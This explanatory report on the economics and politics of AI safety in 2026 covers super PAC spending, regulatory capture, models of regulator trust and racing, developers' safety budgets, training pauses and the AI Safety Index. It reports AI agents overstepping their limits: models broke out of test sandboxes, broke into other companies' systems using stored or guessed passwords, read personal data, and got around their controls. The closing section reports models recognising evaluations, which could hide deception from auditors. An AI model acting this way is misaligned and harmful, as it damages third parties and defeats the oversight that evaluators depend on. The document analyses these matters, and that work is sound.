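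Brockman had promised Leading the Future another $25 million but withdrew the pledge after OpenAI staff objected. Employees can evidently pressure a company over its politics as well as its working conditions.

In November, 41 of the 48 candidates for Congress backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were almost certain to win anyway, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it was more effective. Only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to Sledge. In one race where the money might have mattered, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost even though the state is heavily Republican.

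The election results are weak evidence of public opinion on AI because Democrats did well almost everywhere and most voters cared more about other issues. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by industry super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, but its tally combines AI money with much larger sums from cryptocurrency companies.

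Winning candidates may not do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI laws. But opponents of regulation need only 41 senators to block most federal bills, which take 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to pass. Lobbying is probably better at preventing federal rules than at removing state ones, and without federal rules, the companies still have to deal with the states.

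### Do safety rules protect the biggest companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want regulation, but critics suspect they want to shut out competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, a pattern economists call regulatory capture. A compliance cost of $50 million a year is minor for a company with $50 billion in revenue but would ruin a start-up. The GDPR's effect on small app developers shows that a rule can drive out small companies even when it has a different purpose.

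In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of hiding a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). In 2026 Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, made a similar charge against both companies, telling the Associated Press that they were building a "moat" by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors and suppliers.

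Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years. Amodei had answered Sacks's charge in more detail in 2025. He pointed out that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts smaller companies from its main requirements. Albergotti also thinks that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe what they say about the dangers of AI.

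The exemption is the strongest part of this reply, since a law that mainly burdens large developers does little to keep small ones out. But the proposed powers to block training or release could still require tests that only the richest developers can afford, and a start-up would have to pass them before earning the revenue to pay for them. Developers that let anyone download their models could also struggle to comply with a rule that requires them to control how people use a model after release.

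A company's motives for supporting a rule matter less than what the rule requires. A rule that a company supports because it hurts competitors can still make AI safer, but if the company already meets the standard, the rule gives it an advantage without any new safety investment. The companies proposed to help design their own audits and choose the auditors. Conrad Stosz, who used to run the US government's centre for testing AI models, noted that they weren't asking for more oversight from that centre.

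### When regulation earns trust

A regulator that people don't trust may do little to increase public acceptance of a technology, as European governments found with GM food. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to study when regulation makes AI safer and persuades people to use it. In the model, users decide whether to adopt an AI product, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. Members of each group gradually copy whoever in the group is doing best.

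Regulators receive funding only when people adopt AI, perhaps through a tax on sales. Enforcing the rules costs a regulator c, and punishing an unsafe developer costs it another v. If x is the share of users who adopt AI and y is the share of developers who make it safe, enforcement changes the regulator's income by

−c − x·(1 − y)·v

Regulators always do better by neglecting their job. Developers then have no reason to pay for safety, because nobody imposes the official fine, however large it is. Users adopt AI only if an unsafe product is still better than none.

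Governments could reward regulators who catch unsafe developers. Suppose enforcement costs $3 million and a regulator gains $10 million, after the cost of punishing, for each unsafe developer it punishes. If everyone uses AI, enforcement is profitable only while more than 30 percent of developers are unsafe. Once most developers behave well, regulators catch too few offenders to cover their costs and stop enforcing the rules. Rewards therefore make some AI products safe, but not all of them.

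The other solution works better. If users know which regulators do their job, they can refuse products that a bad one oversees. A regulator that receives funding b from each adopted product now loses that money by neglecting enforcement, so enforcement changes its income by

b·x − c − x·(1 − y)·v

If all developers are safe and everyone adopts AI, a diligent regulator with $10 million in funding keeps $7 million after enforcement costs, while a negligent one gets nothing. Developers will pay for safety as long as the fine exceeds what they would save by neglecting it.

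In this example, regulators benefit from enforcing the rules only if more than 30 percent of users are willing to adopt AI when a good regulator oversees it. If fewer are willing, regulators don't enforce the rules, which gives the other users no reason to change their minds. A country that starts with little trust could therefore stay that way.

Two-thirds of the 2,064 American adults in a May 2026 survey doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate uses of AI, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three groups they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts, 33 percent a new federal agency and 21 percent AI companies. Evaluators chosen by developers may struggle to be seen as independent, especially if they can't publish everything they find.

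The model also leaves out harm to people other than users, so it fits everyday chatbot failures better than crimes committed using AI. Governments usually fund real regulators, so users can't cut a bad regulator's funding by refusing to buy AI. Voters can demand a better regulator, but they too need a way to tell which regulators do their job.

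## Competition, investors and what AI developers spent in 2026

Regulators, courts, customers and voters can make carelessness expensive for a developer. Caution is expensive too, because competitors can sign up customers while the developer is still testing its model. Investors could push for either caution or speed, because they lose money if an accident ruins the company but bought their shares expecting it to grow fast.

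### How a race lowers safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

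A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely, while if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team has to drop its own safety below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then just under s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)·s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile once s is larger than Δ/e, so the safest level at which the leader can still win is

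s = Δ/e

or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 1, the leader chooses 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If e is 0.4, the leader chooses 0.5, and if e is 0.2 or less, it takes every precaution.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. Suppose each of n teams gets a random capability between 0 and μ. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(n·e). If every team knows all the capabilities, the winner's average safety is μ/((n + 1)·e), because the average lead is μ/(n + 1). For two teams with a μ of 0.6 and an e of 1, safety falls from 0.3 to 0.2. With five teams, it is lower in both cases, at 0.12 and 0.1. Frontier developers know quite a lot about their rivals because they can test each other's products.

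The model assumes a single race with only one winner. Real developers can finish second and still earn billions, and some precautions make their products more useful. The model is more realistic if developers expect that whichever company automates its own research first will pull permanently ahead. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, using AI to build better AI is the core of the business plan, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

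Competition has already changed how at least one developer uses its computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, after a new Google model beat OpenAI's in independent tests. OpenAI then moved resources from long-term research to the chatbot, according to ten current and former employees cited in The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company said it often refused requests for computing power from researchers who didn't work on language models. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account and said long-term research still received most of the company's computing power.

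OpenAI's safety researchers had made a similar complaint before. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never kept the promise. Executives turned down the team's requests, and its more ambitious ideas stalled. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

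Competition for staff can make AI developers more interested in responsible practices. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He claims those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this idea but suspects some candidates name a practice mainly to please Anthropic.

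### Can developers afford to be careful?

The economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that more profitable American airlines tended to have fewer accidents. She studied 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986, and the relationship was strongest among the smaller ones. A company short of money may put off maintenance because the savings are immediate, while an accident may never happen. Poor management could also cause both losses and accidents, so the correlation doesn't prove that a lack of money made airlines dangerous.

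Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, and it raised over $100 billion more in November. But it has also agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi. It can't cancel most of these contracts, so it has to keep paying for the computers even if it delays a model.

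Anthropic has plenty of cash, but its income is less secure. Two customers without long-term contracts provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. The company can therefore easily pay for safety staff and testing, but it would struggle to pay its future computing bills if it stopped growing.

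### When the Pentagon punished Anthropic's limits

Some customers object to a developer's precautions. In 2025 Anthropic won a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy could exploit.

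The designation threatened much more than one contract, because military suppliers might have to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and the first rulings were mixed.

Refusing to allow a use of a model takes few staff and little computing power, but the developer can lose sales, and in this case a competitor was ready to take them. The government also sent Anthropic contradictory signals. Four months after the Pentagon punished the company for being too restrictive, the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions because it thought the safeguards on Anthropic's new models were too weak.

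### How much do developers spend on safety?

No frontier developer appears to publish an audited figure for its safety spending. Accountants have no standard definition of AI safety, and company accounts combine spending on it with other research, security and staff costs. Outsiders have tried to estimate safety spending from staff numbers, publications and total costs.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated staffing and suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". Staff counts depend heavily on job titles, and can miss an engineer who protects model weights or fixes a dangerous fault as part of another job. They also leave out computing power, which is a much larger expense. Employing 100 safety engineers at $1 million a year each would cost $25 million a quarter. That is about a quarter of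 one percent of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Another method is to calculate the share of a developer's publications that are about safety. In an informal tally of titles up to 2025, this share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, but the tally left out a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. Counting publications also gives a short post the same weight as a year-long project. The method's biggest weakness is that developers publish safety research partly because it makes them look good, but keep their best ideas for improving models secret, so safety may well make up a larger share of their published work than of all their work.

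Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, has broken down three developers' costs in 2025. Computing for research and development made up about 42 percent of Anthropic's expenses, 45 percent of MiniMax's and 59 percent of Z.ai's. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, come from published financial documents, while Epoch AI pieced together Anthropic's from press reports. It estimated Anthropic's expenses at $9.7 billion. Anthropic's draft prospectus later gave operating expenses of $12.65 billion, about 30 percent more, though the two totals may not include the same items.

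Even perfect figures of this kind wouldn't show how much developers spent on safety. Developers use the same computers to test a model for dangerous behaviour and to make it better at programming, and some work serves both purposes. To measure safety spending, a developer would have to label each project as it ran and let an outsider check the labels.

Changes in safety investment are a little easier to observe than totals, because a company that moves staff or delays a model often announces it. Developers had many reasons to make such announcements in the second half of 2026.

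### The agent incidents of 2026 and what companies did about them

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. On 5 August Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, and blamed a faulty configuration that gave the model internet access. The dates come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

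OpenAI announced the first large response on 18 August. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and promised not to pass this cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If a company spent $10 billion a quarter on computing and a tenth of that computing needed such monitoring, the extra cost would be $200 million.

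In remarks quoted by thezvi, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. OpenAI's research chief reportedly told *MIT Technology Review* that the company had moved 5 to 10 percent of its computing power to safety. That would be a large amount, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how much computing power safety work had before or what OpenAI counts as safety. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

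In August Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down. But by the end of the month it had suspended some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks.

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI development to slow, Cawley reported in *No one is prepared for the consequences* (2026). He wanted minimum safety standards set by law or international agreement, and voluntary slowdowns until they were in place, according to Gândul's *Avertisment fără precedent din partea șefului cercetării OpenAI*. Amodei published his own call for a slowdown the next day. Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, said he agreed.

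On 18 September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. The model guessed a password in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed the break-ins only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in late September, after another agent got around its controls. On 28 September it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were concerned about unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had already paid to develop this model and now couldn't earn anything from it. The loss was limited because OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra and could reuse much of the work in a later model.

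Anthropic made its largest announcement on 30 November. It had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also hold back new frontier models from general release until it was better at detecting misuse. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, reportedly about 150 engineers in all, to alignment, security and related work, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, so the second group alone was about 2 percent of its staff.

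Anthropic also set up restricted computer clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. It now waits 14 days before using a new, more capable model for research on improving future models, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that is three months ahead would lose half its lead in six weeks. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. At that rate, a six-week delay sets a developer back about as much as a three-month delay would have in 2025.

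Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date. Anthropic also decides for itself when the safety work is good enough, and it kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The METR employees working inside the company could perhaps check when training starts, but Anthropic hasn't said that anyone will check the 14-day rule.

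Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published how many staff or how much computing power they moved to safety after the incidents. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is mostly a repost of other articles. Google may have spent a great deal without announcing it, since it already had large security teams before the incidents. But similar incidents did not lead every company to make the same public sacrifices.

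### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic announced on 1 June, weeks before the July incidents, that it had filed a confidential draft prospectus for a public share offering. It published the prospectus on 26 October and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The offering initially raised about $81 billion, a record, and a private share sale raised another $26 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*.

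Nearly a third of the prospectus was about risks. Besides the training delay of more than a month and the warning about faster rivals, it included new details of the incidents, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Four models had escaped their test environments in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them, faced with an impossible task, used a stored password to take control of another organisation's system and then read someone's personal data.

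Wharton School professor David Hsu told CBS News that Anthropic was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while acknowledging that safety might not keep up (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Investors still ordered about seven times as many shares as were on sale (Mint, *Anthropic shares tumble 10% after blockbuster IPO, erase debut gains*). This suggests that they could tolerate a delay of about a month, but it doesn't show that they wanted one, because most were probably buying because they expected the company to grow.

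Shareholders who dislike a delay can't easily overrule it. A single special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, as thezvi explains. Other investors can still push down the share price by selling, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduces the value of its employees' shares.

OpenAI had also filed confidentially for a listing in June, but Altman later indicated that it wouldn't go ahead while safety risks were growing, according to the Los Angeles Times. The company now hopes to list in 2027.

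### Did investors reward the delay?

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay. There are several reasons to doubt that this rise proves investors value safety.

Investors had known about the delay for five weeks because it was in the prospectus. The new information was mainly the delay's exact length, the transfers of staff and the pause in general releases. Amodei also published detailed proposals for new laws that day, and investors could have been reacting to those.

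MSCI, which compiles stock-market indexes, added Anthropic to its global index at the close of trading on 30 November. Index funds promise to hold the same shares as an index and have to buy a new member around the time it joins, so many funds had to buy Anthropic's shares that day, whatever they thought of the delay.

The share price also moved sharply without any news about safety. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). By the close on 27 November, the last trading day before the announcement, they had recovered to $91.88, 24 percent above the low. They rose another 8.3 percent on 3 December, when Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join one of its main indexes.

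Some of these price movements had little to do with Anthropic. A wider fall in technology shares helped push the price below the $83 IPO price, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Analysts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* also pointed to the large number of new shares on the market. Investors were still working out how to value a company with such a short financial record, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

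Even in a calmer market, Anthropic's share price might not have revealed what investors thought of the delay. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. The rise of $14.57 therefore added roughly $260 billion to its value. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so losing all of its revenue for six weeks would cost less than $8 billion, and the delay should cost far less than that. A loss of $8 billion would be about half a percent of the company's value, too small to detect among daily price swings of 5 or 10 percent.

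Economists normally use months of earlier trading to estimate how much a company's shares move on an ordinary day, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the announcement. A study of several developers' delays over several years might show whether investors reward or punish developers for delaying.

### Why did the companies spend more?

The companies had several motives at once, and the order of events counts against relying on any one of them alone.

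AI developers had good reason to fear regulation by the autumn. The June export restrictions had shown that officials could take a model off the market, and investors expected the Democrats' gains in the midterms to bring stricter rules. A company that acts early may have more influence over those rules. Anthropic was trying to influence them in October by promoting a draft bill that would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Tech Trenches. But OpenAI's first pause came in August, well before the midterms, and Google and Meta faced the same politicians without announcing comparable transfers of staff or computing power.

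When an agent breaks into another company's computers, the victim may be able to identify the developer and sue it. That risk helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic first responded, in August, mostly by tightening the tests and training runs in which a break-in could happen again. It explains less about why Anthropic later delayed a model that it hadn't started to train.

Anthropic also had an ordinary business reason for part of its delay, since anyone who stole the weights would get a product it had spent heavily to develop. The only reason the prospectus gave for waiting was to protect weights and other intellectual property, while Amodei's essay five weeks later also mentioned alignment. A company that cared only about profit might have delayed training to prevent theft, though perhaps not for as long.

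Critics suspect the companies were mostly thinking of their reputations. Tech Trenches lists occasions in 2026 when Anthropic's warnings came shortly before or after a product launch or a step towards going public. Gândul reported that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI agreed with OpenAI's warnings in September but said they could look like self-interested hype unless the company disclosed more of its reasons. Concern for sales alone can't explain much, since OpenAI's revenue apparently kept growing after the Hugging Face break-in. But both companies also needed the goodwill of staff and officials, who had learned a lot about the incidents.

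The flotation gave Anthropic mixed incentives. Another accident just before the sale would have been disastrous, but so would signs that the company was falling behind. Securities law also required it to disclose facts it might have preferred to keep private. The flotation can't explain why OpenAI made similar sacrifices while postponing its own listing.

The best evidence of sincere concern comes from before the incidents. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This evidence is ambiguous, because releasing a model that is good at finding security holes could also have led to lawsuits or a ban. Many people at OpenAI were already sincerely worried about dangerous AI in 2023 and 2024, but its safety team still couldn't get the computing power it had been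 promised.

The incidents may have changed how likely the companies thought an accident was. In the earlier accident model, a company spends more on safety when it thinks an accident is more likely, just as it does when it would bear more of the harm. Total spending therefore doesn't show whether outside pressure increased or the companies became more worried. The incidents probably did both, since they were evidence of danger and also attracted regulators, lawyers and journalists.

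Different motives should have different effects once circumstances change, as the table shows.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Fear of regulation | Spending falls after Congress passes a weak law that overrides state rules |
| Legal exposure | Companies work mainly on harm that a victim could trace to them, and their lawyers' advice comes before the decisions |
| Reputation | Companies expand the measures that outsiders can see and neglect the rest |
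| Flotation | Anthropic cuts back once its early investors and staff have sold their shares, while OpenAI does more as its own listing approaches |
| Security needs | Anthropic starts training as soon as the weights are safe from theft, even if the alignment work is unfinished |
| Sincere concern | A company keeps paying for safety when a competitor overtakes it and nobody outside would notice a cut |

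The most useful evidence would be internal budgets and dated records of who proposed each safety measure and why. The states suing OpenAI may be able to obtain some of these records, and evaluators working inside the companies could see others if developers allow it.

Anthropic's decision in January could also provide evidence about its motives. The company has promised to extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. If a competitor releases a better model in the meantime and Anthropic still waits, commercial motives will become a less convincing explanation. If it starts on time, outsiders won't know whether it finished the safety work or was unwilling to wait longer.

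## Which kinds of safety the pressure pays for

Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. Readers can't tell from this figure which dangers the work addressed. A developer could double its safety spending without making the public safer if it worked only on problems that outsiders can see.

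### When only some of the work is visible

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks when their employer can measure only some of them. One example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

In the main version of the model, an hour of effort is equally hard for the worker on either task. If the employer pays a bonus for only one task, the worker gains by spending every hour on that task. An employer that needs both tasks done may do better to pay a fixed wage, as long as people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

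Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff, and the value of their work on a problem is the square root of the number of people working on it. Half of them work on harmful answers, which anyone can test for, and half look for hidden faults that could make a future model dangerous. The total value is √50 + √50, or about 14.1. If a regulator starts grading the answers and the developer moves 40 people from hidden faults to harmful answers, the total falls to √90 + √10, or about 12.6. The developer would have to hire another 31 people to work on harmful answers to bring the total back to 14.1. That would increase its safety staff by 31 percent without making the public any safer than at the start.

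Pressure does this damage only if the developer moves people away from the less visible work. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A developer could do this by giving long-term safety research its own team and a budget that product teams can't use. According to law professor Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), OpenAI promised such a team a fifth of the company's computing power but gave it only 1 to 2 percent.

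### Paperwork and cheating

If a law is vague, companies can decide what counts as obeying it. The US Civil Rights Act banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in a 1992 article that this left employers to define the term and measure their own compliance. Virtually all American companies now have policies against discrimination, but women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs, according to CASBS's *Working law*, a summary of Edelman's 2016 book.

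Underrepresentation has other causes too, so it doesn't prove that the policies failed. Edelman's more worrying claim is that the policies changed how judges understood compliance, so that courts began to accept an employer's policies and procedures as evidence that it had treated people fairly. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) describes this process.

AI laws leave similar room for symbolic compliance. Under California's SB 53, each developer decides how much risk its safety framework allows. If all developers publish similar frameworks, a judge might accept one as proof of reasonable care without asking whether it prevents accidents.

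A numerical limit is harder to meet with paperwork, but a company can cheat on the measurement. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that used clues such as the position of the steering wheel to detect an official emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls up fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the difference by measuring emissions while driving, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015.

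The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, but for years cheating was cheaper than making the cars clean. Drivers had little reason to complain, because the cars ran well and the fumes mostly harmed other people. Boeing deceived officials who relied on the company's employees for information, but Volkswagen's software could get a car through even an independent laboratory's tests.

### Five kinds of safety work

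A developer's commercial incentive to do each kind of safety work depends largely on who can see that work fail and who suffers when it does.

| Safety work | Who can see a failure | Who bears the harm | Strongest pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable answers and sensible refusals | Customers, often within days | Mostly customers | Lost sales |
| Child protection | Families with access to chat logs | Young users and their families | Lawsuits, state officials and the press |
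| Security of model weights | The developer, if it detects the theft | The developer and the public | The developer's own losses |
| Prevention of weapons misuse | Perhaps nobody before an attack | The public | Legal duties and control over sales |
| Control of highly autonomous systems | The developer, and sometimes the victims | Customers, other companies and possibly everyone | Lawsuits and sales for small failures, law for large ones |

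Customers notice when a model gives wrong answers or refuses a harmless request, but not when it refuses dangerous requests from other people. Competition for customers therefore encourages developers to reduce refusals, including some that prevent crimes.

Lawsuits over harm to minors gave developers a reason to protect children from sudden, well-documented harm, but slower harm is harder to prove. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the effects of regular use on "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior" are not yet fully understood, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. If a chatbot slightly weakens a child's friendships over several years, the parents have no single event to sue over and may never suspect the chatbot.

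Developers have their own commercial reasons to protect their model weights. But if a theft would cost the developer $5 billion in sales and do $50 billion of damage to others, the developer bears only about 9 percent of the total harm. Customers can't easily add to the pressure, because they can't see how good the protection is. Anthropic's prospectus warns that spies might apply for jobs under false identities, as CBS News reports, and few customers could judge how well the company screens its staff.

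Preventing weapons misuse depends most on government, since customers and courts put little pressure on developers to prevent it. A regulator can demand safeguards before anyone is hurt, but it has to know whether they work.

Customers want an agent that won't delete their files, and a company can sue if an agent breaks into its computers. Developers therefore have good reason to prevent failures that leave evidence. They have less reason to check whether a model that behaves well now would cause harm if it had more power, since nobody has anything to complain about yet. Developers also use their newest models internally before customers see them. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from this internal use, but it sets no limit on the risk.

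### What the AI Safety Index shows

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers in six areas. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. For the summer edition, its staff gathered company documents, test results and news reports, along with survey answers from five of the developers, and organised this evidence under 37 indicators. They stopped collecting it on 3 June 2026.

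Seven outside experts then graded the developers, each in the areas closest to their own work. They judged against a fixed standard instead of ranking the companies, and could give more weight to the indicators they considered important. The institute averaged their grades in each area and then averaged the six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

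The last column of the table shows the average grade across all nine developers, counting an A as 4, a C as 2 and an F as 0.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | 1.6 |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | 1.3 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | 1.2 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | 1.0 |
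| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | 1.0 |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | 0.4 |

Six of the nine developers failed on existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or surpass people. The developers as a group did best at sharing information, which outsiders can easily check, and worst at existential safety, which is hardest for customers and courts to judge.

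The Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both received a C- for current harms, better than Meta, but failed in risk assessment and existential safety. Chinese rules require security assessments before release and cover what models should refuse to do, while no binding national rule explicitly addresses the most extreme risks. The grades fit the idea that developers concentrate on what the law requires. But DeepSeek is subject to the same rules and got only a D- for current harms, so the rules can't fully explain the grades.

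Mistral came last although it is based in the EU. This is a poor test of whether the AI Act works, because the European Commission couldn't fine developers until two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

Five developers had published and updated safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The experts found few measurable limits in the frameworks and weak independent oversight. At OpenAI, for example, senior managers can override their safety advisory group. The companies may be complying in the way Edelman described, although vague frameworks may also reflect uncertainty about what to measure.

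The grades are only a rough guide to safety investment. The institute can't check most company claims, so a developer with excellent private research could get a worse grade than one that writes good reports. The institute says it can't assess spending on protecting model weights at all, because companies rarely disclose it. Low grades for existential safety may also reflect the difficulty of the problem. Some experts doubted the main research methods, so a developer could spend a lot on them and still get a low grade.

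The institute's own politics also influence the Index. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organised, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing about policy. Small differences between companies are also unreliable, because only a few experts graded each area and their individual grades are secret. The report lists OpenAI's overall grade as a C in one place and a C+ in another.

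### When a model recognises the test

An AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do this. In about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated assessment in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicions that it was being tested (Fortune, 2025). Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Apollo Research could not rule out that the model rarely deceived anyone during tests partly because it suspected it was being tested.

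Anthropic suggested that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Even if this fairly innocent explanation is right, the test would be a poor guide to how the model behaves at other times. For a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common. The small increase is mildly reassuring, but the model could often recognise a test without mentioning it, so auditors can't just count the transcripts in which a model mentions being tested.

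An auditor can conclude much less from a clean result if the model can recognise tests. Someone who runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures can normally be 95 percent confident that the model fails less than 0.3 percent of the time. If the model recognised 900 of the tests and might have behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 are informative. Those 100 support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3 percent, and the auditor may not know which 100 they were.

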